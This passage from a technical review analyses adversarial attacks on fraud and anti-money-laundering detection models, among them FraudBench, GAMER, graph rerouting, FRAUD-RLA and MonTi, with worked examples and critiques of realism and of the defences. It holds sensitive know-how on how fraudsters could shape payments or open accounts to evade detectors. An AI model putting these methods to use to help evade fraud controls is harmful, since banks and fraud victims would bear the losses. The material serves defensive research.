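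|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 0.683 | 0.598 | – | 0 | – | – |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.412 | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.501 | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

The card payments have no C1 or C2 results because their fields are anonymised, so nobody can write meaningful rules for them.

On Lending Club, the attack found hundreds of times as many valid records when it had to follow the rules as it did under protocol B, which didn't require it to. A tester who used protocol B would therefore wrongly conclude that the model was almost perfectly safe. The PR-AUC of 0.105 is about the lowest possible when 20% of loans default, which means that the attacked model ranked nearly every defaulter as safer than nearly every borrower who repaid.

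Protocol A, by contrast, overstates the damage an attack can do. On Sparkov it reduced the PR-AUC from 0.626 to almost zero, but none of the records that flipped the model's prediction were valid. Under C2, the PR-AUC was still 0.501.

### Why the mask helps on one dataset and not on another

On Lending Club, the mask raised the number of valid flips from 2,071 under C1 to 2,832 under C2, even though it restricted the attacker to fewer fields. The valid flips under C1 were 73.2% of the total, so there were about 2,829 flips altogether, almost the same as under C2. The count rose because all the flips under C2 were valid.

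It probably did so by protecting rules that the instalment repair doesn't cover. For example, a borrower can't have more open credit accounts than total accounts. Under C1, the attack could change either number and break the rule. Both numbers come from credit-bureau records, which a borrower can't edit, so the mask freezes them. The attack still worked because the network relied heavily on fields that borrowers do influence, such as the loan amount and their stated income.

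On IEEE-CIS, the same calculation gives about 198 flips under C1 and 4 under C2, so there the mask removed nearly all the flips. Zeng, Bi and colleagues conclude that the danger depends on how much the fields an attacker can change overlap with those the model relies on. In IEEE-CIS, much of the useful information is in internal fields that the payer can't edit.

However, the figure of 4.3 probably understates the risk. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, after the attack changes the numbers that encode a category, it repairs them by setting the largest to 1 and the others to 0. With a budget of 0.1, a 1 can fall only to 0.9 and a 0 can rise only to 0.1, so the repair always restores the original category. The attack could never switch a payment to a different type of card, even though a fraudster can buy one.

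Boosted trees have no gradient for CAPGD to follow, so Zeng, Bi and colleagues compared the three kinds of model using Square Attack, a black-box method based on random search, under A and B only. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network ranked most robust under A and least robust under B. However, its PR-AUC under B was 0.432, almost the same as without an attack, so the B ranking mostly reflects how well the models perform when they are not attacked.

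### The defences in FraudBench

The defence results use protocol C2, except those for card payments, which use protocol A. All figures are PR-AUC under attack. Z-score clipping moves any value more than three standard deviations from the training average back to that limit.

| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Z-score clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
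| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked examples, did best on the three datasets with rules. On Lending Club, the network trained this way scored slightly higher under attack than the undefended network did without an attack. But the training and the test used the same kind of attack at the same scale, so the result doesn't show how the network would perform against a fraudster who made larger or different changes.

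Clipping did not help, because an attack that moves each number by a tenth of a standard deviation will rarely push it past a limit set at three standard deviations. Clipping also discards real information about very large payments, which may be why it made the Sparkov result so much worse.

The ensemble's results are hard to interpret. Its lead on card payments is based on about ten frauds in each test set, because the experiment used a tenth of the data and kept a fifth of that for testing. Its scores on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov are far below the undefended network's. Zeng, Bi and colleagues describe C2 only for CAPGD and don't explain how they applied a gradient attack to an ensemble that contains boosted trees.

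The researchers acknowledge that three runs may be too few for data with so little fraud. Some of the models were also weak before any attack. On Lending Club, the network's PR-AUC was 0.308, compared with 0.20 for random guessing, so the dataset with the most striking attack results also has one of the least useful models. The test sets came from random splits rather than later dates, so they don't show what happens as fraud changes over time.

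None of the four tables is a graph, and a mask of changeable fields would be harder to write for one. For example, a fraudster can lower the share of an account's neighbours with earlier alerts by paying a few accounts with clean records. A tester might overlook this and freeze the column for that share, because the bank calculates it and the account holder can't edit it directly.

### Counting the cost in money

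Zeng, Bi and colleagues also accept that their budget measures distance in standard deviations and not the attacker's expenses. Kireev and colleagues had earlier proposed replacing distance with cost. In their model, each changed feature has a price, the prices add up, and the attacker's profit is

profit = gain − total cost of the changes.

For IEEE-CIS they assumed that changing the device type costs $0.10, changing the email domain $0.20, and getting a different type of payment card about $20, based on darknet prices at the time. Making all three changes costs $20.30, which leaves a profit of $179.70 on a fraudulent payment of $200 but a loss of $5.30 on one of $15, a difference that a distance limit would not capture.

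Their attack is a greedy search that, at each step, makes the change that moves the model's score furthest per dollar. With a limit of $10 per transaction, it changed the decision on 45% of the IEEE-CIS transactions that the models had classified correctly, averaged over three kinds of model. With a $30 limit, it changed 57%. A new card costs more than $10, so the 45% required only a different device type or email domain. FraudBench's budget ruled out categorical changes like these on the same dataset. The models differ too, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that a low count under C2 can come from the budget as much as from the model.

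Successful attacks on one of the neural networks made an average profit of $125. This figure overstates the attacker's gain because it counts the whole payment as profit and ignores the chance of getting caught. Kireev and colleagues note that a tester could account for detection by subtracting the expected loss it causes. A defender doesn't need exact prices, because a model that is robust against an attacker with the lowest plausible costs is also robust against one who pays more.

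The simplest defence would be to drop every field that a fraudster can change. Kireev and colleagues tested this as a baseline, and accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5% on IEEE-CIS, where they treated only three kinds of field as changeable. On a set of home-loan applications, where 28 of 33 features were changeable, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 55.6%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

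### Using a feature only some of the time

Tan and colleagues, some of whom work at the payment company Ant Group, propose a compromise in which the model uses each changeable feature at random. They describe fraud detection as a game between the detector and a fraudster who wants to maximise his profit. Falsifying a feature costs him C. It raises his expected takings by ΔU if the model uses that feature, and by nothing if it doesn't. When the model uses the feature with probability p, falsifying it earns him p · ΔU − C on average. The detector sets

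p = min( 1, C / ΔU ),

at which point falsifying the feature gains him nothing. The model always uses features that cost more to fake than they return, and it uses the others less often the cheaper they are to fake.

In Tan and colleagues' worked example, a successful fraud brings in $50 and falsifying one feature costs $4. If the model always uses the feature, the fraudster falsifies it, evades detection 37.6% of the time and makes $14.80 per attempt. If the model never uses it, he evades detection 25% of the time and makes $12.50. Solving the game with these payoffs shows that the bank does best when the model uses the feature at random 47% of the time, which reduces his profit to $11.48. Tan and colleagues print 45% and $11.34, which don't quite follow from their payoffs.

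The full system, GAMER, runs two models, one using all the features and the other using a random selection drawn with these probabilities. If the two scores differ by more than they usually did on the training data, GAMER treats the transaction as falsified and uses the second model's score. Otherwise it uses the first's. If the first model flags a payment as fraud, the flag always stands, since a fraudster would falsify features to avoid being flagged, not to cause it.

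Tan and colleagues tested GAMER on payments between businesses at a large online payment company, with 302 features per payment and customer complaints as labels. They trained it on data from October and November 2022 and tested it on the following two months, which included a wave of attacks in January 2023 that doubled the company's loss rate. The company's analysts concluded that fraudsters had found flaws in the detection system and falsified their transactions to exploit them. Nearly all other attacks studied in this field are simulated.

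GAMER raised F1 by about 24% both with TabNet, a neural network for tables (from 0.550 to 0.683), and with LightGBM, a boosted-tree model (from 0.534 to 0.666). The best of four kinds of adversarial training reached 0.583 with TabNet. The 67.5% improvement reported in the abstract is an average of daily comparisons with GAMER's own all-features model, whose F1 collapsed in January.

The company's security experts sorted the features into three groups and set their costs at $81, $72.25 and $42.25, against a profit of $100. The formula would then give probabilities of 0.81, 0.72 and 0.42. Tan and colleagues instead used 0.9, 0.85 and 0.65, the square roots of the unrounded ratios, which match an approximation for ΔU from the simulated experiments. The real-world test therefore used changeable features more often than the stated costs imply. Exact costs may not matter much, since errors of up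 to 300% in the assumed costs reduced F1 by only 6.5% on average in simulations on IEEE-CIS.

A more serious limitation is that the January fraudsters had adapted to the company's old system. The test shows that GAMER would have caught more of those attacks, but nobody had yet tried to evade GAMER. The only evidence on how fraudsters respond to it comes from its later deployment. Tan and colleagues report that it raised fraudsters' estimated costs by about 20%, that daily attack attempts fell by 10–20%, and that attackers moved to other payment platforms. They don't describe a controlled comparison, so other causes could explain part of the fall. If the attackers did move, other platforms took on some of the fraud that the company avoided.

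The game also treats each feature as a separate purchase, which doesn't suit a graph well. A fraudster who pays $42 for an aged account gets its age, payment history and links to honest counterparties together. A tester would do better to put costs on actions, such as opening an account or sending a payment, and use the bank's own code to calculate which features change.

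## How can transactions be arranged so that a trained model misses them?

A fraudster who wants to evade a trained model has to choose payments and recipients that bring the model's score below its threshold. Researchers treat this choice as an optimisation problem. The model's parameters θ stay fixed, and the attacker picks a changed graph Ĝ to

minimise f(A, Ĝ; θ), subject to cost(G, Ĝ) ≤ Δ.

Here f(A, Ĝ; θ) is the score of account A, G is the graph without the attack, and Δ is the attack budget, such as the number of edges the attacker may add or reroute. A fraudster who only needs a score below the threshold can instead look for the smallest change that achieves it.

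### The toy account again

In the toy model, account A has a value of 0.9 and neighbours valued 0.8 and 0.7. Its score is half its own value plus half the mean of its neighbours' values, and the bank flags scores of 0.6 or above. A then pays honest accounts valued 0.1, one after another, and nothing else about A changes.

| Honest accounts added | Mean of A's neighbours | A's score |
|---|---|---|
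| 0 | 0.750 | 0.825 |
| 1 | 0.533 | 0.717 |
| 2 | 0.425 | 0.663 |
| 3 | 0.360 | 0.630 |
| 4 | 0.317 | 0.608 |
| 5 | 0.286 | 0.593 |

The attack needs at least five edges to succeed. Each new edge lowers the score by less than the one before, from 0.108 for the first to 0.015 for the fifth. A's score stays above 0.5 however many honest accounts it pays, because its own value contributes 0.45 and the neighbours' mean can't fall below 0.1. This attack would therefore never work if the bank set its threshold at 0.5.

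Rerouting existing payments is more effective than adding new ones. If A can redirect its two existing payments to honest accounts, the suspicious neighbours drop out of the average and the score falls to 0.5 after two changes instead of five.

The right attack also depends on how the model combines the neighbours' values, and an attacker who guesses this wrongly wastes his payments. If the toy model took the maximum instead of the mean, A would start at 0.85, and adding five honest neighbours would not change that because the account valued 0.8 would still be the maximum.

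The new edges also affect the accounts at the other end. For example, an honest account scores 0.1 if it and its only neighbour are both valued 0.1. Once A pays it, its neighbours' mean rises to 0.5 and its score to 0.3. The bank still wouldn't flag it, but it now scores higher than other honest accounts. An attack can therefore reduce a ranking-based measure such as PR-AUC by lowering the scores of frauds, raising the scores of honest accounts, or both.

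### How a gradient chooses among edges

The attacker in the toy example had an easy choice because all the honest accounts were identical. If A could pay any of 1,000 accounts that differed from one another, there would be about 8 trillion ways to choose five of them, so the attacker couldn't try every combination.

An attacker can add or delete edges greedily, making the most useful change each time. Nettack, an attack that Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann published in 2018, works this way. According to Heijmans and colleagues, Nettack and its successor Metattack established the field's standard set-up, in which the attacker may change a limited number of entries in a table of which nodes are connected. Later methods search over many edges at once using the model's gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes as each input number changes slightly. An edge either exists or doesn't,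 so it can't change slightly, and these methods therefore work in three steps.

**Relax.** The attacker pretends that edges can exist in part and gives each possible new edge k a weight wₖ between 0 and 1. In the toy model, the neighbours' mean becomes

mean = (0.8 + 0.7 + Σ wₖvₖ) / (2 + Σ wₖ),

where vₖ is the value of the account at the other end. When all the weights are zero, raising wₖ changes A's score at a rate of (vₖ − 0.75)/4. That is −0.163 for an account valued 0.1, −0.063 for one valued 0.5 and +0.038 for one valued 0.9. These rates exaggerate the effect of a whole edge (paying the account valued 0.1 really lowers the score by 0.108), but they put the three candidates in the right order.

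After each gradient step, the weights of the candidate edges may add up to more than the budget, so the attack projects them onto the nearest set of weights within it. For example, if the budget is two edges and three candidates have weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the total is 2.3. Subtracting 0.1 from each gives the nearest set within the budget, which is 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5.

Finally, the attacker treats the weights as probabilities and samples whole edges. He discards the 28% of draws that include all three edges, because they exceed the budget. He tests the rest on the model and keeps the one that does the most damage.

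### Rerouting one payment among several

The table of connections that Nettack changes has one entry for each pair of accounts, so it can't represent a multigraph, in which the same two accounts can be linked by several payments. An attacker may want to reroute a payment made on 3 May without changing another made between the same accounts on 4 May. Heijmans and colleagues represented each payment separately with an incidence matrix, which has a row for every account and a column for every payment. Each column contains −1 in the sender's row and +1 in the receiver's.

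In the following example, A pays B twice and B pays C once. The last column shows the first payment again after relaxation.

| Account | Payment 1 | Payment 2 | Payment 3 | Payment 1, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0.7 |
| C | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0.2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The relaxed column means that the attack reroutes payment 1 with probability 0.3 and, when it does, picks C twice as often as D. Payment 2 has its own column and is not rerouted. The attack never changes a payment's sender, amount or date, and it never adds or removes payments.

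To get gradients for these columns, the Delft group rewrote two existing multigraph networks, Multi-GIN and Multi-PNA, as calculations on the incidence matrix. The search then adjusts the probability of rerouting each payment and the probabilities of its possible new recipients.

A large graph has too many of these numbers to store. One of the datasets in the study has 5.1 million payments and 515,000 accounts, or about 2.6 trillion combinations of payment and recipient. The attack therefore works in blocks, using a method that Geisler and colleagues developed for simpler graphs in 2021. It picks a random set of payments and a few possible recipients for each, and optimises only those. It periodically discards the half of the payments with the lowest rerouting probabilities and draws new ones. The memory it needs depends on the size of the block rather than the graph.

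Rerouting can leave traces. Money that returns to its sender (A pays B, B pays A) or travels in a triangle is a common feature of laundering, so a bank might keep count of these short cycles and notice a sudden change. To discourage such changes, the attack can add a penalty to the quantity it minimises:

attack loss + λ · [ (change in 2-cycles)² + (change in 3-cycles)² ] / 2n,

where n is the number of accounts and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Parallel payments between the same two accounts count once. The study stops at three because the same counting formula starts to include routes that revisit accounts when cycles are longer.

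### Results on artificial patterns

The first experiments used artificial graphs of 8,192 accounts and roughly 49,000 payments. A Multi-GIN network with six rounds of message passing had to recognise which accounts took part in each of 11 patterns. These included fan-in (many accounts paying one), cycles of two to six accounts, and scatter-gather, where money spreads out and comes together again. Training and test graphs were separate, and the main measure was macro PR-AUC, the unweighted average of PR-AUC across the 11 patterns.

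The network scored 99% without an attack and 80% after the attack rerouted 10% of the payments. Detection of cycles of five and six accounts fell from nearly perfect to below 60%, while detection of scatter-gather patterns fell much less. The number of payments an account sends didn't change, because the attack only alters recipients. Rerouting the same number of payments at random did less damage to the detection of almost every pattern.

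With λ at 0.05, the cycle penalty considerably reduced the change in the number of short cycles but barely weakened the attack, with macro PR-AUC under attack rising from 79.5% to 80.4%. Larger penalties weakened the attack further without making it much less visible. But this is a weak test of whether a bank would notice the attack. The penalty covers only totals for the whole graph, so the attack can break a triangle in one place and create one elsewhere. Heijmans and colleagues also acknowledge that a monitor could track other statistics.

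Part of the fall from 99% to 80% may reflect patterns that no longer existed after the attack. The attack's objective compares the network's predictions on the rerouted graph with the labels from the original graph. If rerouting a payment breaks a cycle of five accounts, a network that stops detecting the cycle is right about the new graph but is counted as wrong. The largest drops were on long cycles, which are easy to break.

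The group then trained new networks on graphs in which the attack rerouted payments again at every training step. These networks scored about 88% under the same 10% attack and close to 99% without an attack. This adversarial training recovered about 8 of the 19 points that the undefended network lost. Rerouting 0.5% of payments during training worked about as well as rerouting 10%.

### Results on simulated laundering

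The second set of experiments used IBM's simulated bank transactions, in which the task is to classify each payment as licit or illicit. The two main datasets, Small HI and Small LI, have illicit rates of 0.102% and 0.051%. The training data came from an earlier period than the test data.

Here the attacker could reroute only illicit payments, and only to other criminal accounts, defined as accounts that send or receive at least one illicit payment at any time. This rule avoids the problem with the labels, because a rerouted payment still runs between two criminal accounts and remains illicit. The budget is a share of the illicit payments. The test period of Small HI had 1,611 illicit payments, so a 5% budget allows about 80 reroutings and a 50% budget about 800.

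For budgets up to 5%, the undefended Multi-GIN lost less than 5% of its PR-AUC on both datasets. At the largest budgets it lost up to a fifth. These losses are relative, so losing a fifth would lower a PR-AUC from 0.60 to 0.48. Random rerouting under the same rules did much less harm, so the choice of payments and recipients matters, and a launderer who shuffles money among his accounts at random gains little.

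The other network, Multi-PNA, gave less consistent results. With half of the illicit payments rerouted, it lost about 3% on Small HI, hardly more than under random rerouting, but about 24% on Small LI. Each result comes from a single trained model and three runs of the attack, so it's hard to say whether the difference comes from the data or the particular model.

When the group let the attacker reroute any payment to any account, including honest people's payments, detection performance fell far more. Rerouting 10% of all payments lowered PR-AUC by 39% to 70% across four datasets, but random rerouting alone lowered it by 19% to 64%. Most of that damage comes from scrambling the bank's records, which no launderer can do, so reporting only these figures would greatly overstate the danger.

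The restricted attack still gives the launderer some unrealistic advantages. One attacker can use all 6,357 criminal accounts in Small HI, though in practice these would belong to many rings that don't cooperate, and some might belong to people who received illicit money without knowing it. The attack also reroutes each payment separately. If an account was due to receive 5,000 euros and forward the money, the attack can send the incoming payment elsewhere and leave the onward payment in place, whether or not the account can cover it.

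### What the white-box assumption does to these figures

In the Delft study, Heijmans and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network's parameters, the complete graph and the labels of all the payments, although a launderer knows none of the parameters and sees only his own part of the graph. They defend this assumption as a worst case, since a model that withstands an attacker who knows everything should also withstand one who knows less.

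That argument holds only for attackers who are limited to the same changes. A launderer with no knowledge of the model might still do better by splitting his payments, changing their timing or opening new accounts, the kind of attack in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024). The search is also approximate and may miss the best set of reroutings, so a fully informed attacker with that budget could cause at least the measured loss of a fifth, and possibly more.

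A fall in PR-AUC also doesn't show how many of a launderer's payments would stay below the alert threshold, which is what matters to him. A bank testing its own model could count those payments directly.

On the IBM data, adversarial training appeared to work very well. Networks fine-tuned against an attack that rerouted 20% of illicit payments lost no more performance when it rerouted 50% than an undefended network lost to random rerouting. PR-AUC without an attack changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The defence did worse against the unrestricted attack. It lowered PR-AUC without an attack by 2.0 to 6.5 points, and on two of the four datasets the defended network was worse than the undefended one until the attack rerouted more than 2% of all payments.

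In all these tests, as in FraudBench, the defence was trained and judged with the same attack. The group made the test stronger by running the search again on each finished network, so the attack targeted the defended model's own parameters instead of replaying old reroutings. But the test could still miss two weaknesses. First, adversarial training sometimes makes a network's gradients uninformative without making the network safer, and then a search that follows gradients fails even though good attacks exist. A tester can check for this with a search that doesn't use gradients. Second, the network may have learned to cope only with rerouted payments. Heijmans and colleagues say that a model trained this way may remain vulnerable to changes in amounts or timestamps, which their attack doesn't alter.

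### Making new transactions on Ethereum

*Simple Perturbations Subvert Ethereum Phishing Transactions Detection* (2024) tested an attack that edited one column at a time in a table of transactions from Ethereum, a public blockchain, without having to produce real transactions. Raising all the transaction values by a uniform amount cut a random forest's accuracy from 99% to 69%, barely above the 68% it would have scored by labelling every transaction benign. The forest flagged only 119 of the 23,472 transactions, although 7,483 were phishing. The same change did not affect a nearest-neighbour classifier, but moving every timestamp forward by a day lowered that classifier's accuracy by 11 percentage points.

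A phisher could not make these edits, because his victims decide how much to send and he has no control over the benign transactions. *The Feature-Space Illusion* (Frankart, Simonetto and Cordy, 2026) restricts the attacker to problem space, where he can change an account's features only by sending valid transactions and paying for them. The attack uses the GNN's gradients to choose which transactions to create. When a ring has several accounts, the attack weights each one by the model's estimate that it is fraudulent, to focus on the accounts most likely to expose the ring.

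The team tested seven GNN architectures on a new dataset, ETHFRAUD-30K, which contains 633,244 real transactions among 30,231 addresses. The attack succeeded against GATv2 78.4% of the time by adding only two or three transactions, at a negligible cost compared with the proceeds of the fraud. GraphSAGE resisted the attack 85.2% of the time and also detected fraud well, with an F1 of 0.905.

GATv2 uses attention, which computes a separate weight for each neighbour from the features of both accounts instead of averaging the neighbours equally. An attacker who can shape transactions to receive large weights could therefore need fewer transactions. Suppose the toy account A pays two honest accounts, each valued at 0.1, and the model gives each of them a weight of 0.4 and each of A's old neighbours a weight of 0.1. The weighted mean is 0.23 and A's score is 0.565, so two payments achieve what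 took five under equal weights.

Frankart and colleagues suggest that GraphSAGE is more stable because it samples neighbours. If the model samples ten of an account's hundred neighbours, it will often miss the two that the attacker added. GraphSAGE may also be more stable because it gives an account's own features separate weights, so it can rely on them when the neighbours are misleading. Comparing whole architectures can't distinguish between these explanations.

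Adversarial training improved robustness by up to 53.6% in architectures that learn how to combine neighbours, but it made the sampling-based models less robust. This is a reason for caution about the Delft results, which come from fine-tuning only one kind of network. An institution that uses GraphSAGE, a sampling-based model, could lose robustness by copying a defence that worked on another architecture.

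Frankart and colleagues proposed combining several architectures in an ensemble because attacks prepared for one architecture often failed against another. The ensemble would help most against an attacker who has a copy of one member, but an attacker who knows about the whole ensemble can look for transactions that lower its combined score.

The 78.4% is the share of attacks that succeeded, so it can't be compared with the Delft group's loss of a fifth, which is the relative fall in a ranking measure over a whole test period. The attackers also had different options, since one could add transactions and the other could only redirect them. Attacks are unusually easy to plan on Ethereum because anyone can read the full transaction history and work out how a new payment would change an account's features, whereas a bank's customer can't see whom their counterparties pay.

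### Preparing an attack on a substitute model

An attacker without access to the model can prepare an attack on a surrogate (or substitute) model. Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, tried this on networks that process a client's payments in order, as a language model processes words. The target was trained on 65% of the data and the surrogate on the other 35%, so the attacker needed thousands of labelled client histories but never saw the target's parameters or scores.

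The more realistic attacks leave the existing history unchanged and add payments at the end. One of them, Concat FGSM, starts with random payments. Merchant types are discrete, but the network represents each one as a list of numbers, so the attack can move those numbers in the direction that most increases the substitute model's error and then pick the real merchant type whose numbers are nearest.

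The table shows how often the payments added by this attack changed the target model's prediction. GRU, LSTM and CNN are three kinds of neural network. In the white-box case, the attacker used the target model itself instead of a substitute.

| Task | Payments added | White-box, GRU | GRU substitute, GRU target | CNN substitute, LSTM target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client's age group, first bank | 4 | 100% | 53% | 70% |
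| Client's age group, second bank | 4 | 95% | 81% | 20% |
| Whether the client will leave | 4 | 65% | 54% | 57% |
| Whether the client will default | 6 | 86% | 56% | 36% |

The attack was always less successful without access to the target model. Guessing the wrong type of network for that model cut the success rate from 81% to 20% on the second bank's data but raised it on the first bank's, so a tester can't assume that an unknown architecture offers protection.

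With two added payments, Fursov and colleagues' best attack changed 88% of age-group predictions for the second bank, 55% of those for the first bank, and 45% of predictions about client departures. They write that changing no more than two payments on average fools a model at least 80% of the time, but these results support that only for the second bank's age groups. Some of the changes must also have corrected the first bank's age model rather than causing new mistakes, because it was right only 56% of the time before the attack.

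The size of the added payments made little difference because the networks relied mainly on merchant type, so the attacks were cheap. This reliance also made the attacks easy to spot, since Concat FGSM kept choosing the same few merchant types. A separate detector identified its sequences with at least 99% accuracy on all four tasks. Payments sampled from a model of ordinary spending looked more natural, but the detector still detected them at least 96% of the time when they came at the end of the history. It did far worse when the attack replaced payments in the middle, which a client can't do. The detector had been trained on examples of the same attacks, so these figures don't show how well it would detect new ones.

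None of the four tasks was fraud detection. A loan applicant has an obvious reason to influence a prediction of default, but few people have a reason to mislead a bank about their age. More importantly for a card thief, the method depends on a large set of labelled histories from a similar bank.

### Learning from accepted and declined payments

Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, designed an attack for a thief who has no such data. Earlier studies of a banking system called BankSealer had assumed that the attacker could read a victim's past payments through malware on the victim's device. A thief with a list of stolen card numbers usually can't. The attack therefore divides the features of a payment into three parts:

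x = (features he controls, features he knows, features he can't see).

An attacker might, for example, control the payment amount and know the card's brand but not how much its owner usually spends. He knows in general how the bank builds its features but not the model's parameters. After each attempt he learns only whether the bank accepted the payment, and if the bank declines it, he may also lose the use of the card.

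FRAUD-RLA uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. A small neural network takes the features the thief knows and produces a probability distribution over the ones he controls. The program draws a payment from this distribution, submits it, and receives a reward of 1 if the bank accepts it and 0 otherwise. It adjusts the network so that payments like the accepted ones become more likely. The distribution is broad at first, so the program tries many kinds of payment, and it narrows as the program learns what works. A thief with a limited supply of cards has to balance trying new kinds of payment, which puts cards at risk, against repeating what has worked, which gives up chances to find something better.

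The experiments used simulated card payments, a public set of real European card transactions from 2013, and artificial clusters of points. The bank's system combined a random forest or a neural network with a rule that rejected extreme values. Lunghi and colleagues compared the program with mimicry, a simpler attack that was given a sample of unlabelled payments to imitate. The table gives the share of all payments accepted so far, including those the program made while it was still learning.

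| Data | Model | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, all features controllable | Random forest | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Simulated, all features controllable | Neural network | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Simulated, card and shop histories unknown | Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Simulated, card and shop histories unknown | Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
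| Real, 25% of features fixed and 50% unknown | Random forest | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% |
| Real, 25% of features fixed and 50% unknown | Neural network | 88% | 94% | 96% | 26% |

On the simulated data, the forest missed 18% of ordinary fraud and the neural network missed 19%, so a test on ordinary fraud would have given the bank no reason to prefer one over the other. But when the thief attacked without being able to see or control the histories, he got 28% of his payments past the forest and 97% past the network.

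The histories seem to have protected the forest because the thief could do little to change them. When he controlled every feature, his success rate against the forest rose to 75% over 4,000 attempts. On the real data, hiding three quarters of the features from the thief or preventing him from changing them protected the forest less, perhaps because the experimenters chose those features at random and sometimes left him in control of the most useful ones.

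Learning to evade the model also costs the thief money. At a 24% success rate, 228 of 300 attempts are declined. If he loses a card with each decline, and a card costs $20, as Kireev and colleagues assumed, he spends about $4,560 before he has learned much of use. Against the neural network he would lose about 60 cards, or $1,200. Limits on how often anyone can try would slow him down further. Lunghi and colleagues name such limits, along with categorical features and delayed decisions, as reasons their attack isn't ready for use against a real bank.

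The data also make the attack look easier than it would be in practice. In the public card data, most features are mathematical combinations of the original ones, so an attacker could not choose their values directly when making a payment. The experimenters also balanced frauds and honest payments in all the datasets, whereas a bank sees very few frauds and sets its model's threshold accordingly.

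Neither FRAUD-RLA nor the attack on payment sequences targets a graph model. In a graph, the thief's earlier attempts would change the features of the shops and devices he used, which would change the scores of his later attempts. FRAUD-RLA draws new hidden histories for each payment, so a shop where 200 cards have just been declined looks no more suspicious than before.

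## What does a fraud ring gain by adding accounts?

Most of the attacks in the previous section added or rerouted payments among existing accounts. A ring can also open new accounts and link them to the ones it wants to protect, which is called a graph injection attack. This is usually more realistic than editing other people's records, because anyone can apply for an account, but the ring would need access to the bank's systems to delete a customer's old payments.

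### One budget, several accounts to hide

Suppose three ring members, each with a suspicion value of 0.8, all pay one another. In the toy model each of them scores 0.8, above the threshold of 0.6. The ring then opens accounts that behave well enough to get a value of 0.1, and links each one to all three members.

| New accounts | New links | Each member's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.683 |
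| 2 | 6 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.590 |

Three new accounts hide the whole ring when its members share them. Without sharing, the ring would need nine new accounts. Both arrangements take nine links, so sharing reduces the number of accounts the ring needs but not the number of payments.

The new accounts have to escape detection too. Each scores 0.45, because all its neighbours are suspicious, and the score falls to 0.31 if the new accounts also pay one another. But then all six accounts are linked to each other, which is the pattern a dense-subgraph search looks for.

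A ring can also share its money. Suppose hiding its three members costs 10, 20 and 60 euros. If they can't share and all have the same limit, each needs a limit of 60 euros, for a total of 180. With a common fund, the ring needs only 90. *When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?* (Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim, 2026) proves that, in general, a gang with one budget never needs more per member than separate attackers with equal limits. The paper's attackers change only their own links and add no accounts, but the same argument applies here because the average cost per member can't exceed the highest cost for any member.

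### How MonTi plans an attack

In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, Choi, Kim and Whang simulate such rings with an attack model called MonTi. The attacker knows the graph and some labels but can't see inside the detector, so he trains a surrogate GNN. He attacks only after the detector is trained.

MonTi first picks the existing nodes that the new ones may link to. It considers every node within two steps of the ring. If there are more than 128, a small neural network scores them and MonTi keeps the top 128. The score depends on a node's features, how many links it has, how many of those go to ring members, and how the surrogate represents the node and the ring.

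A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, then processes the ring members, the candidates and the new nodes. It repeatedly updates the numbers that describe each node based on those of all the others, so the plan for one new node can depend on the plans for the rest.

MonTi derives the new nodes' features and links from the same final numbers, whereas most earlier injection attacks set one before the other. It keeps numerical features between the lowest and highest values in the original graph. If the features are yes-or-no, it sets as many to yes as the average node has.

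MonTi scores every possible link from a new node to a ring member, a candidate or another new node. It gives each new node its highest-scoring link to a ring member, then places the remaining links wherever the scores are highest. With three new nodes and nine links, one node could get seven links and the others one each, whereas earlier methods would have given each node three.

MonTi learns by trying its plans on the surrogate. For each ring member, it subtracts the surrogate's benign score from its fraud score, counts negative results as zero, and averages the results:

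loss = mean over ring members of max( fraud score − benign score, 0 ).

If the differences for three members are 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, the loss is 0.167. The third member already passes as honest, so making it look more honest would not lower the loss, and MonTi can use its links on the other two. The loss is only a proxy for the number of members hidden. Reducing 0.4 to 0.3 lowers it as much as reducing 0.1 to 0, but only the second change brings a member to the point of passing as honest.

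Once MonTi has trained on some rings, it can plan attacks for others without further training. It never queries the real detector.

### Results with a plain GCN as the surrogate

Choi and colleagues used three graphs whose nodes are news articles (GossipCop-S), Yelp reviews (YelpChi) and medical insurance claims (LifeIns) rather than accounts. The detectors were CARE-GNN and PC-GNN, which select neighbours partly by similarity, and GAGA, which combines neighbours in groups. The surrogate was a GCN, a simple GNN with no special protection against fraud. The table gives the percentage of the rings' fraudulent nodes that each detector missed. The earlier attack is whichever of four existing injection methods did best.

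| Graph | Detector | No attack | Best earlier attack | MonTi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop-S | CARE-GNN | 48.0 | 60.7 | 88.4 |
| GossipCop-S | PC-GNN | 55.6 | 66.3 | 89.4 |
| GossipCop-S | GAGA | 21.7 | 25.8 | 41.3 |
| YelpChi | CARE-GNN | 29.8 | 34.8 | 55.6 |
| YelpChi | PC-GNN | 59.1 | 63.6 | 94.2 |
| YelpChi | GAGA | 28.0 | 28.8 | 29.6 |
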